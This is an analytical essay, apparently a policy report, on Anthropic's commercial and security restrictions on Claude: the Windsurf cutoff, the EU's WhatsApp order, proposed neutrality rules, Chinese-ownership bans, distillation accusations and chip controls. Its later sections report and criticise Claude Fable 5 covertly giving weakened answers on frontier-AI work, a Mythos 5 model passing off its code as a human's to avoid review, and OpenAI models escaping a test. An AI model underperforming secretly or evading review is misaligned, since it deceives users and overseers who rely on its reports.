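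Windsurf's case resembles *Aspen Skiing* in that Anthropic had been selling to Windsurf voluntarily, then turned it away even though it was willing to pay. But if Anthropic was short of computing power, it could sell the same capacity to another customer without sacrificing anything. Windsurf could also still get Claude from other hosts, and its users could bring their own keys, whereas the owner of the fourth ski area couldn't buy tickets at any price.

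A bigger obstacle is that *Aspen Skiing* applies only to a company that has monopoly power or is dangerously close to it. When a supplier without that power refuses to sell, it inconveniences the customer and loses the business, but the customer can buy elsewhere, which may not be possible when a monopolist refuses. In a 1945 opinion on the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly not enough.

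Anthropic took about 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. These figures, which Ramzanali and Rajan cite, come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. A plaintiff might do better by arguing that coding models are a separate market. But Windsurf was promoting Gemini as a "strong alternative" on the day it announced the cutoff, which would weaken any claim that nothing could replace Claude.

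All three of Anthropic's restrictions were probably legal under current antitrust law, but that doesn't mean they were good for competition. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* lists refusals to deal among the practices that most threaten competition in AI, and proposes amending the Sherman Act, the main American law on monopolies.

### Europe's order on WhatsApp

European law is stricter with dominant companies, as Meta found when it shut other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp. Businesses connect to WhatsApp through an API, whose terms had placed no limit on general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning them. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 for assistants already on WhatsApp, leaving Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one.

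The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December. In March, Meta let the assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission considered so high that it amounted to the same ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Disobeying the order could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover.

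This was an interim order, issued before the Commission had decided whether Meta broke the law. The Commission had to show only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. It had used this power only once before under its current rules, in 2019. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, argued that the market could tip towards Meta before a normal investigation ended. The order lasts until the Commission's final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first, according to Ribera (2026), *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*.

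Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that it let OpenAI and other huge companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had a point about who benefits, since Ribera said that half the complainants were American AI companies, though she also named small assistants such as Luzia and Poke. Meta had also argued that technical pressures justified the ban, much as Anthropic blamed strain on its systems. The Commission rejected that argument (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta appealed in August.

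The order might not survive. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, an EU court suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health in 2001, and the Commission later withdrew it.

Anthropic withdrew access it had already granted to Windsurf, which could matter under EU law. Steptoe, a law firm, also explains that a company that has never had access must generally show that it can't compete without it, but the Commission can establish an abuse more easily when a dominant company withdraws existing access.

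The two cases differ in how hard the supplier was to replace. The Commission found that WhatsApp had apparently dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. People stay on WhatsApp because their friends use it, and no assistant can move those friends to another service. Windsurf only had to send its requests to a different model. The switch was inconvenient and lost it customers, but it took only days. EU regulators can find dominance at lower market shares than American courts usually require, but they would still have had to show that Anthropic could act without worrying much about OpenAI and Google.

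### The case for AI neutrality

Ramzanali and Rajan want a law that would apply without proof of dominance. They model it on net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not slow down or block websites that compete with its own services. Under their draft bill, a company that sells access to a model could not discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. It would have to treat its own applications the same as everyone else's, and publish its prices and policies on refusing service.

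They believe their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Ramzanali and Wheeler make the same case in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026), which compares AI models to railroads and telephone networks. Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015.

A ban on open refusals might lead suppliers to discriminate in ways that are harder to see. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) expects them to exclude rivals through small, persistent reductions in quality, and proposes regular measurements to detect this. An auditor would send similar requests from comparable accounts and investigate if one customer's slowest responses, or its rate of refused requests, stayed more than 15% worse than the others' for a week without a documented reason. This audit would miss a model that responds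 promptly but gives worse answers on particular subjects, which is closer to what Anthropic did when it limited Claude Fable 5's help with building rival models.

One objection to neutrality rules is that they are premature. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) argues that regulators are intervening in AI before they can identify any significant harm to competition, and that digital markets often change leaders suddenly. The paper is mainly about big technology companies' investments in AI developers, but the market for models supports its general point. OpenAI's share of API spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to about a quarter two years later. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of temporary leaders may be worse for startups than one permanent monopolist, because small advantages compound quickly. This is possible, but Windsurf's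 quick move to other models is evidence against it.

Their bill also has practical problems. It does not define "similarly situated", so it might not have protected Windsurf, since a startup about to belong to OpenAI is arguably in a different situation from an independent one. It forbids a supplier to favour its own products when computing power is scarce, so in April 2026 Anthropic might have had to ration Claude Code along with OpenClaw. That would be fairer to OpenClaw, but *Trinko*'s concern about investment applies, because a company that can't give its own products priority has less reason to build capacity. The bill sets no minimum company size, so a new developer with 1% of the market would have the same duties as Anthropic, though its refusals would hurt hardly anyone and the paperwork would be a greater burden on it.

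The bill also lacks a clear safety exception for cutting off careless customers or withholding models too dangerous to sell widely. It only lets a supplier act against malicious or illegal activity, respond to security incidents, and refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, it favoured some customers over others, which could be challenged under a neutrality law. Anthropic could have argued that the discrimination was reasonable, and would probably have won, but legislators could easily remove the doubt by adding an exception for documented safety risks. Someone would have to check the documents, because otherwise suppliers could justify any commercial cutoff on safety grounds.

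Anthropic did not cite safety for any of these three restrictions. It cited contract terms for OpenAI, capacity for the agent programs, and both capacity and rivalry for Windsurf. The restrictions are therefore not evidence that its safety arguments are a pretext, or that it behaves responsibly. They do show that Anthropic will withhold Claude from a competitor for ordinary commercial reasons, so it is fair to ask for evidence when the company cites national security, as it did when it barred Chinese-owned companies in September 2025.

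## Blocking Chinese-owned companies and distillation

In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would start blocking their API requests in July. OpenAI did not officially serve the country, but many developers there reached its models through virtual private networks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). OpenAI said only that it was blocking traffic from regions it did not support. Alibaba and Zhipu promptly invited the affected developers to switch to their models, so the block sent customers to two of OpenAI's Chinese competitors.

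Anthropic's terms excluded China too, but Chinese companies could still buy Claude through subsidiaries abroad. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation controlled from a country where it does not sell, including any company more than 50% owned by companies based there. A Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent lost access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. The Decoder reported that the rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea.

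Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so Claude might serve the Chinese military. It added that these companies could use distillation to advance their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from America and its allies. Anthropic therefore named competition among its reasons from the start, though it presented it as a matter of national interest.

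An Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's annualized revenue was then a little over $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4%. The rule is a poor commercial weapon because most of the companies it covers, such as a Chinese-owned bank or games studio, do not build frontier models. Refusing to sell to them does nothing to slow a rival laboratory and may give it new customers.

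### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer writes or collects many tasks, sends them to a strong "teacher" model, and saves the answers. The developer discards the bad answers and trains its own "student" model to predict the rest, one token at a time, until the student answers in much the same way as the teacher. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

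The teacher model's reasoning is often more useful for training than its final answer, because a student model learns little about algebra from seeing only that x is 7. American developers therefore hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning. A developer can also use the teacher model to score the student model's outputs, then train the student to get higher scores.

Distillation is legal in itself, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It cannot reproduce everything the teacher model can do. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that it mainly helps near the start of the later training stages, when a model is learning how to approach a new kind of problem. The model then goes through a great deal of reinforcement learning, attempting tasks and being rewarded by the training software when it succeeds. Lambert thinks distillation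 matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability.

Distillation is hard to detect because a single request usually looks harmless. Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar requests aimed at one narrow skill, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It also uses classifiers trained to recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and can require customers it suspects to prove their identity. An honest company that runs thousands of similar requests to test its product might resemble a distiller, so stricter detection probably inconveniences some legitimate customers.

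### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through their internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

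On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, about a larger campaign. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Alibaba did not immediately respond. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a keen programmer might send, which is why Anthropic has to compare accounts.

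Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the number of laboratories to seven and gave much higher counts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
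| MiniMax | 13 million | No new count |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; allegedly bought transcripts from resellers |

The counts do not show how much any model improved. Some of Alibaba's exchanges were for ordinary programming on its research systems, and one coding task can take dozens of exchanges. If a task takes 50, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges amount to about 3 million tasks. Lambert puts a typical training set for this purpose at around a million prompts, so the volume was probably large enough to matter. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February were probably too few to matter, and Lambert thought they might have been used for a small experiment.

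Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. If so, they exposed those customers' private data to a foreign company, which would be hard to defend as standard industry practice. Anthropic has published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify which company was behind each account.

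### From banning accounts to threatening sanctions

In early April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying of their models. Anthropic had already said in February that it was sharing technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing makes sense because if only one laboratory bans a distiller's fraudulent account, the distiller may move to a competitor.

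It also carries a legal risk. The *Colgate* decision protects a company that decides alone whom to supply, but competitors who agree to refuse a customer may be running an illegal boycott. By Menlo Ventures' figures, these three took 88% of business spending on model APIs in 2025. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to discuss the arrangement but said his team monitored collaboration in AI. He was open to "creative solutions" as long as the division could still stop unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

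Exchanging lists of stolen credit cards is unlikely to raise antitrust problems, but agreeing on which customers count as distillers would be riskier, especially if the list came to include American startups. Anthropic evidently saw some legal uncertainty, because its June letter asked Congress to clarify the antitrust rules so that laboratories could share this information, according to RANE (2026).

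A White House memo that April called unauthorised distillation by Chinese companies "unacceptable", and the State Department told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. China's embassy in Washington had denied the accusations and said that Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property, TechRadar reported.

Officials had few legal tools, however. Export controls cover chips and software but not questions sent to a model or its answers. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," said Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration quoted by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to some uses of American technology through the cloud, but it was still in committee in June.

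The Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, two days after the letter to the senators, but nothing shows that the letter caused the restrictions. According to Freifeld, officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could exploit the models.

On 21 July, five days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine whether Chinese open models relied on stolen technology. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," he told Fox Business, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He later said the Commerce Department's Entity List was also an option.

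Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration treated small-scale or authorised distillation as normal and industrial-scale distillation through fake accounts as theft. Asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Axios it was "definitely a technical issue". Just Security published the opposite argument, that private defences had proved insufficient and the government should escalate in stages through the Entity List and financial sanctions.

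Adding a company to the Entity List would stop it from copying Claude, and could also cut it off from American chips, software and cloud services. A laboratory that owed 5% of its progress to distillation could lose much of the other 95% as well. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had put no company on the list over distillation by mid-October.

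### How much Kimi K3 owed to Claude

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made the most specific accusation. According to The Express Tribune (2026), he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3 and had probably trained its models on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. He did not publish the information. DW (2026) reported that Moonshot denied K3's performance came from distillation and credited original improvements to the model's architecture.

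The dates offer little support for Kratsios's claim. After the June shutdown, Anthropic did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July, so the public had access to it for only about 18 days in total before Moonshot launched K3. Lambert concluded that Fable 5 had probably had no effect on K3. China's Ministry of Commerce also pointed to the short interval between American and Chinese releases, and said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). However, a laboratory can do some late training in two weeks, so the dates do not rule out a small contribution from Fable 5.

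Anthropic's September report doesn't give Kratsios much support either. It describes Moonshot collecting answers mainly from Claude's Opus models, and describes only Zhipu as having targeted Fable. But the report also makes Moonshot's denial harder to believe, because a company is unlikely to carry out 23 million exchanges that contribute nothing. K3 probably benefited from older versions of Claude, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much.

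It is equally unclear how Chinese laboratories caught up more generally. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason, AsiaOne reported, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. In August, Lambert's newsletter Interconnects similarly called Zhipu's next model "really not a distillation story" in *GLM-5.3*. Anthropic later alleged that before releasing that model, Zhipu had distilled another American laboratory's best model to improve its own model's hacking ability. Both accounts could be true if distillation contributed a great deal to the model's hacking ability but little to the model overall.

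### Chip export controls

The United States also restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Anthropic has long supported this. Amodei argued on Anthropic's website in July that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than America's unless it buys American chips. In his view, distillation partly defeats the restrictions because it needs much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models within a few months of the frontier.

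Anthropic conveniently concluded from this in its February post that distillation strengthened the case for chip controls. It argued that much of the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories came from American models, so people were wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls had failed, and that distilling at scale also needs chips. This may be true, but it leaves little that could count against the policy, since weak Chinese models could be taken as evidence that controls work and strong ones as evidence that America needs more of them.

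Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, opposes the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025, arguing they had pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei and sped up China's own chip industry. Nvidia had just written off $4.5 billion on chips it had designed for the Chinese market and could no longer sell there. If Huang is right, the controls delay China by a few years but make it a stronger competitor later. That trade-off could be bad for Nvidia but still worthwhile to someone who, like Amodei, expects the next few years to be decisive.

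Both companies' positions suit their businesses. Nvidia gains from every additional chip buyer, while Anthropic gains from slower competitors and perhaps from cheaper computing. On 19 November 2026 a new Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) linked to a report that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. That drop would save a company renting 100,000 of them at the going rate about $460 million a year, although the price may have fallen for other reasons.

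Anthropic does better on consistency over time. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which gave Amodei a good reason to stop talking about chip exports, but he was still calling for tighter controls in July 2026.

### What a company without rivals would do

One way to separate the security argument from the commercial one is to imagine a company with Anthropic's models and fears but no competitors. The measures it would still take can be explained by security or ordinary good management, while those it would drop probably have to do with competition.

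Such a company would certainly ban accounts opened with stolen credit cards. It would probably also refuse to sell to organisations that a hostile government could force to cooperate, since that danger does not depend on who else sells AI. Anthropic's ownership rule passes this part of the test fairly well, particularly because it also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, which have no laboratory close enough to the frontier to threaten Anthropic's business.

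The imaginary company would also worry about distilled copies that lack its safeguards. Anthropic reported in September that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. If the finding is correct, a company worried only about safety would have to guard against distillation in general. Much of Anthropic's case depends on this finding, but other researchers cannot yet check it because Anthropic gave no details of the experiments.

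But Anthropic's contract terms forbid training competing models whether or not they are dangerous, and only commercial interest explains a ban that broad. A company without rivals would have no reason to stop an American startup from distilling Claude into a harmless, well-protected coding assistant. Anthropic's investors would expect such a ban. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert whom Osmonbekov interviewed, thought investors would mainly worry about future profits if Alibaba could copy Claude cheaply.

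The test cannot settle the case of a Chinese frontier lab. For anyone who shares Amodei's fear of an authoritarian state overtaking the United States in AI, slowing that lab is the security goal, and a ruthless competitor would want the same thing.

Evidence on *fit to the hazard* is more useful here. Determined laboratories allegedly got around the ownership rule by using thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic says its safeguards against hacking worked better. By its account, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, gave up, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. Protecting a dangerous ability directly also avoids blocking harmless uses, such as a Chinese-owned bank getting help with its paperwork.

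### The charge of hypocrisy

American laboratories trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in June that he found it "ironic" for companies to claim fair use of public data and then restrict distillation of their own models. Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, after a judge found it had downloaded millions of pirated books.

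The judge who objected to Anthropic keeping pirated books had also ruled that training on books was fair use, so SiliconANGLE went too far in suggesting that American law considered Anthropic as guilty as the Chinese firms. But American copyright law does not protect text that no human wrote, so Claude's answers may have weaker protection than the books did. Officials who call distillation "theft" would probably have to allege fraud, breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets.

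American companies also build on Chinese models. Asia Times reported that the American lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. According to PBS, the company behind Cursor acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model. China's commerce ministry called the American position a double standard. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Moonshot had published those models for others to use, so companies did not need fake accounts to access them.

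Anthropic still fails the *self-application* test, because it took authors' work without permission when that was useful and now objects when others take its own. This undermines its moral complaint about theft but not its security argument. A copied model that helps someone build a weapon is just as dangerous whether or not the original developer pirated books.

### Whether the blocks slowed Chinese laboratories

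Until the summer of 2026, there was little sign that the blocks had slowed Chinese laboratories. Moonshot released K3 two years after OpenAI's block and ten months after Anthropic's ownership rule. Fortune (2026) described K3 as a Mythos-level model that had arrived months ahead of schedule. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put China's lag at a few months, down from as much as five years. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Chinese laboratories might have advanced faster without the blocks, but nobody has measured this.

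Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The Business Times reported that one of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the industry as under pressure from both the American government and American laboratories.

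These reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and a company that is running late may prefer to blame foreigners. But the chip rule had been in force for only a week, so it cannot explain much of the delay, which makes the claim about distillation safeguards more credible. Technical defences introduced during 2026 seem to have been more effective than two years of bans based on country and ownership.

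The Chinese laboratories are adapting. Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If the delays continue, they will also hurt American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which run Chinese open models and will have to wait longer for better ones.

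## Claude Fable 5's limits on helping to build rival models

Anthropic's rules on Chinese ownership and distillation limit who may use or copy Claude. When the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also limited what customers could build with the model. If a customer asked for help developing a frontier model, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without the customer knowing. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up less careful developers. The limit also slowed anyone trying to catch up with Anthropic, whose own researchers could still use the full model.

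### What the system card disclosed

Anthropic listed the limit under the name "frontier LLM development" in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card it published for both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind Claude and its competitors. Anthropic gave three examples of such work, which were designing AI chips, building the systems that spread training across many chips, and building the software for pretraining, the first stage of training a model.

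*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the original text. When Anthropic's software detected a request of this kind, it would alter the request or adjust the model to make the answer less useful. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, most of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

That estimate does not show how accurate the detection was. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns frontier development, and the software catches it but also wrongly flags two others. It would then affect 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic estimated, but two-thirds of the weakened answers would go to people doing something else.

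Fable's other new safeguards sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic told the user when this happened. Its launch post listed these three categories and promised to inform users every time, but left out the limits on helping to build rival models. The LessWrong analysis called this omission misleading. Anthropic deserves some credit for openness because it disclosed the limits in the card, and outsiders might never have discovered them otherwise. But a customer who had read all 319 pages of the card still could not tell which answers Anthropic had weakened.

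### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's reasoning in section 1.5 has four steps:

1. Strong models speed up the development of further models.
2. Other developers could use that help to build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's, without matching safeguards.
3. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but terms restrain only the customers who obey them.
4. The model itself should therefore hold back, which "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

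Anthropic had published the second step in a February 2026 risk report, so it did not invent the concern for Fable's launch. This counts slightly in its favor on *consistency over time*, although it already had a lead to protect by February.

The evidence for the first step was mixed in June. Anthropic's original text cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Elsewhere, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. Among the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, it described a case in which Mythos 5 had tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These statements are compatible because a speed-up well short of doubling can still be worth keeping from a rival.

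However, by withholding Fable, Anthropic would deprive a rival only of Fable's advantage over the next best model the rival could get. A project that would take 12 months without AI would take about 8.6 months if Opus 4.8 made the work 1.4 times as fast, and 8 months if Fable made it 1.5 times as fast. Losing Fable would therefore delay the rival by about two and a half weeks.

By November there was stronger evidence for the first step. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). METR also measures time horizons, the length of tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the tasks take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving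 rapidly*, found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic still had not counted Mythos 5.2, its newest model, as crossing the company's own threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy, but it based this on what it expected from future models. METR's outside estimate is better evidence than either of Anthropic's statements, because the company had reason to stress the speed-up when it justified limiting customers and to play it down when its own policy might require more safeguards.

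The second step is true of some developers and false of others. Anthropic wrote only that they would not "necessarily" have commensurate safeguards. Under Fable's limit, a laboratory with a detailed safety framework got the same weakened answers as one with none. Anthropic would have had trouble telling them apart, because customers can hide who they are and a published framework may not describe what a company really does. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, even though OpenAI is one of the more safety-conscious developers.

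Anthropic's own safeguards may not have been sufficient either. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. If so, each advance Anthropic makes also gives such a state something new to steal.

The third step is the strongest because a limit based on the content of a request works no matter who sends it. A contract clause will not deter a laboratory willing to open thousands of fake accounts, as Anthropic says several Chinese laboratories did. The limit also affects people who had not been held back by the terms in practice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's consumer terms, read literally, could forbid almost any AI research, but AI researchers were widely using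 Claude Code anyway.

### Why Anthropic hid the limit

The first three steps don't require secrecy, since Fable could have refused openly. The LessWrong analysis, which was mostly critical, offered the best argument for hiding the limit. Attackers often get past a safeguard by trial and error, changing a request slightly and checking whether the system still blocks it. The UK AI Security Institute had recently automated this method and used it to defeat Anthropic's classifiers. If the system shows a notice when it limits an answer, attackers know at once whether an attempt has worked. If it only gives a slightly worse answer, they can't be sure, because the flaw could be an ordinary mistake.

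Readers of the analysis disagreed about whether weakened answers would fool a serious laboratory. One thought that Chinese developers would learn to recognise them within a few hours and treat them as refusals, so Anthropic would deceive only ordinary users. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen the model's best work would struggle to tell what was missing.

Anthropic's own explanation was more about its schedule. In a post on X, which appears in frb's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company wrote that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let Anthropic release Fable quickly with very few harmless requests flagged by mistake.

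But Anthropic had chosen visible safeguards for biology and hacking, where someone who gets past them could do more immediate harm. It probably did so because it had been running classifiers in those areas for longer and trusted them more. If so, secrecy was a way to meet a release date, and Anthropic could have delayed Fable until it had a robust classifier for AI development too.

Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher, similarly argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that if Anthropic's leaders had really considered this safeguard non-negotiable, they would not have released the model with such an unclear version of it. They also had a commercial reason to avoid a delay. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before.

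### The objections

Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict help with biology and hacking, and called the company consistent for doing so. He objected to the hidden limit because it misled users, and called a model that quietly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned AI". He concluded that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics".

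Safety researchers have a particular reason to dislike hidden degradation. They use the word "sandbagging" for a model that deliberately performs below its ability, and they worry that an AI with its own aims might do this to deceive its testers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* observed that a customer would see the same behaviour from Fable, although Anthropic was responsible for it. Anthropic's system card listed undermining research at other large AI developers as one of the ways a misaligned Claude might contribute to a catastrophe, but Anthropic deliberately built a mild form of that behaviour into its product.

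The limit could also have harmed AI safety research. People who study how a model works internally, or who train small models to behave better, write much of the same software as people who build frontier models. The LessWrong author had spoken to many friends in safety research, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, so they were very reluctant to use Fable. If Claude wrote the code for a new training method and the method failed, even a researcher whom Anthropic had never flagged could not have told whether the idea was bad or the limit had made Claude's code worse.

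Secrecy would also have made the detection harder to improve. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had often blocked harmless requests, and users' complaints helped the company correct them. Users wouldn't have known to report mistakes made by a hidden limit. If Anthropic had gradually widened the limit to cover more kinds of work, they might have blamed the worse answers on a general decline in the model.

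Dean Ball, then at a Washington think tank and soon to join OpenAI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would find Claude "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part of their work. Neyshabur's claim is probably exaggerated, because Anthropic aimed the limit at work on frontier models, but users had no way to check.

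Some of these critics had interests of their own, such as Lambert, who builds open models that compete with Claude. But Goldman reported that the critics also included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and commercial rivalry does not explain those experts' reaction.

### Who lost and who kept the full model

Anthropic does badly on the first of the five tests, *who pays*. Its revenue at the time was about $47 billion a year, so if 0.03% of traffic brought in 0.03% of revenue, the affected requests were worth about $14 million a year. Under the hidden version, Anthropic would not have lost even that much, because customers would have kept paying Fable's price, twice that of Opus, for answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

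The limit would have had little effect on OpenAI and Google, which could use their own best models for their research. It would have hurt developers with no comparable model more. These included the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of using fake accounts, but also universities, startups and people building open models, most of whom could not afford to train a dangerous frontier model even with Fable's help. The limit would also have barely affected a rich, careless American developer with a strong model of its own.

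The limit does somewhat better on *fit to the hazard*. It blocked one kind of work and left a Chinese-owned bank or an American startup free to use Fable for everything else, if they could get access. Its main fault was that it applied to all users alike. Anthropic could have vetted safety researchers and given them the full model, as it does in other fields. It invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the version with fewer safeguards in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

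Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was allowing itself to use the best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Anthropic's system card supports his claim that the company used the model for its own research. It describes extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before release, including to investigate a new way to steer models' behaviour and to work on the software that tests them.

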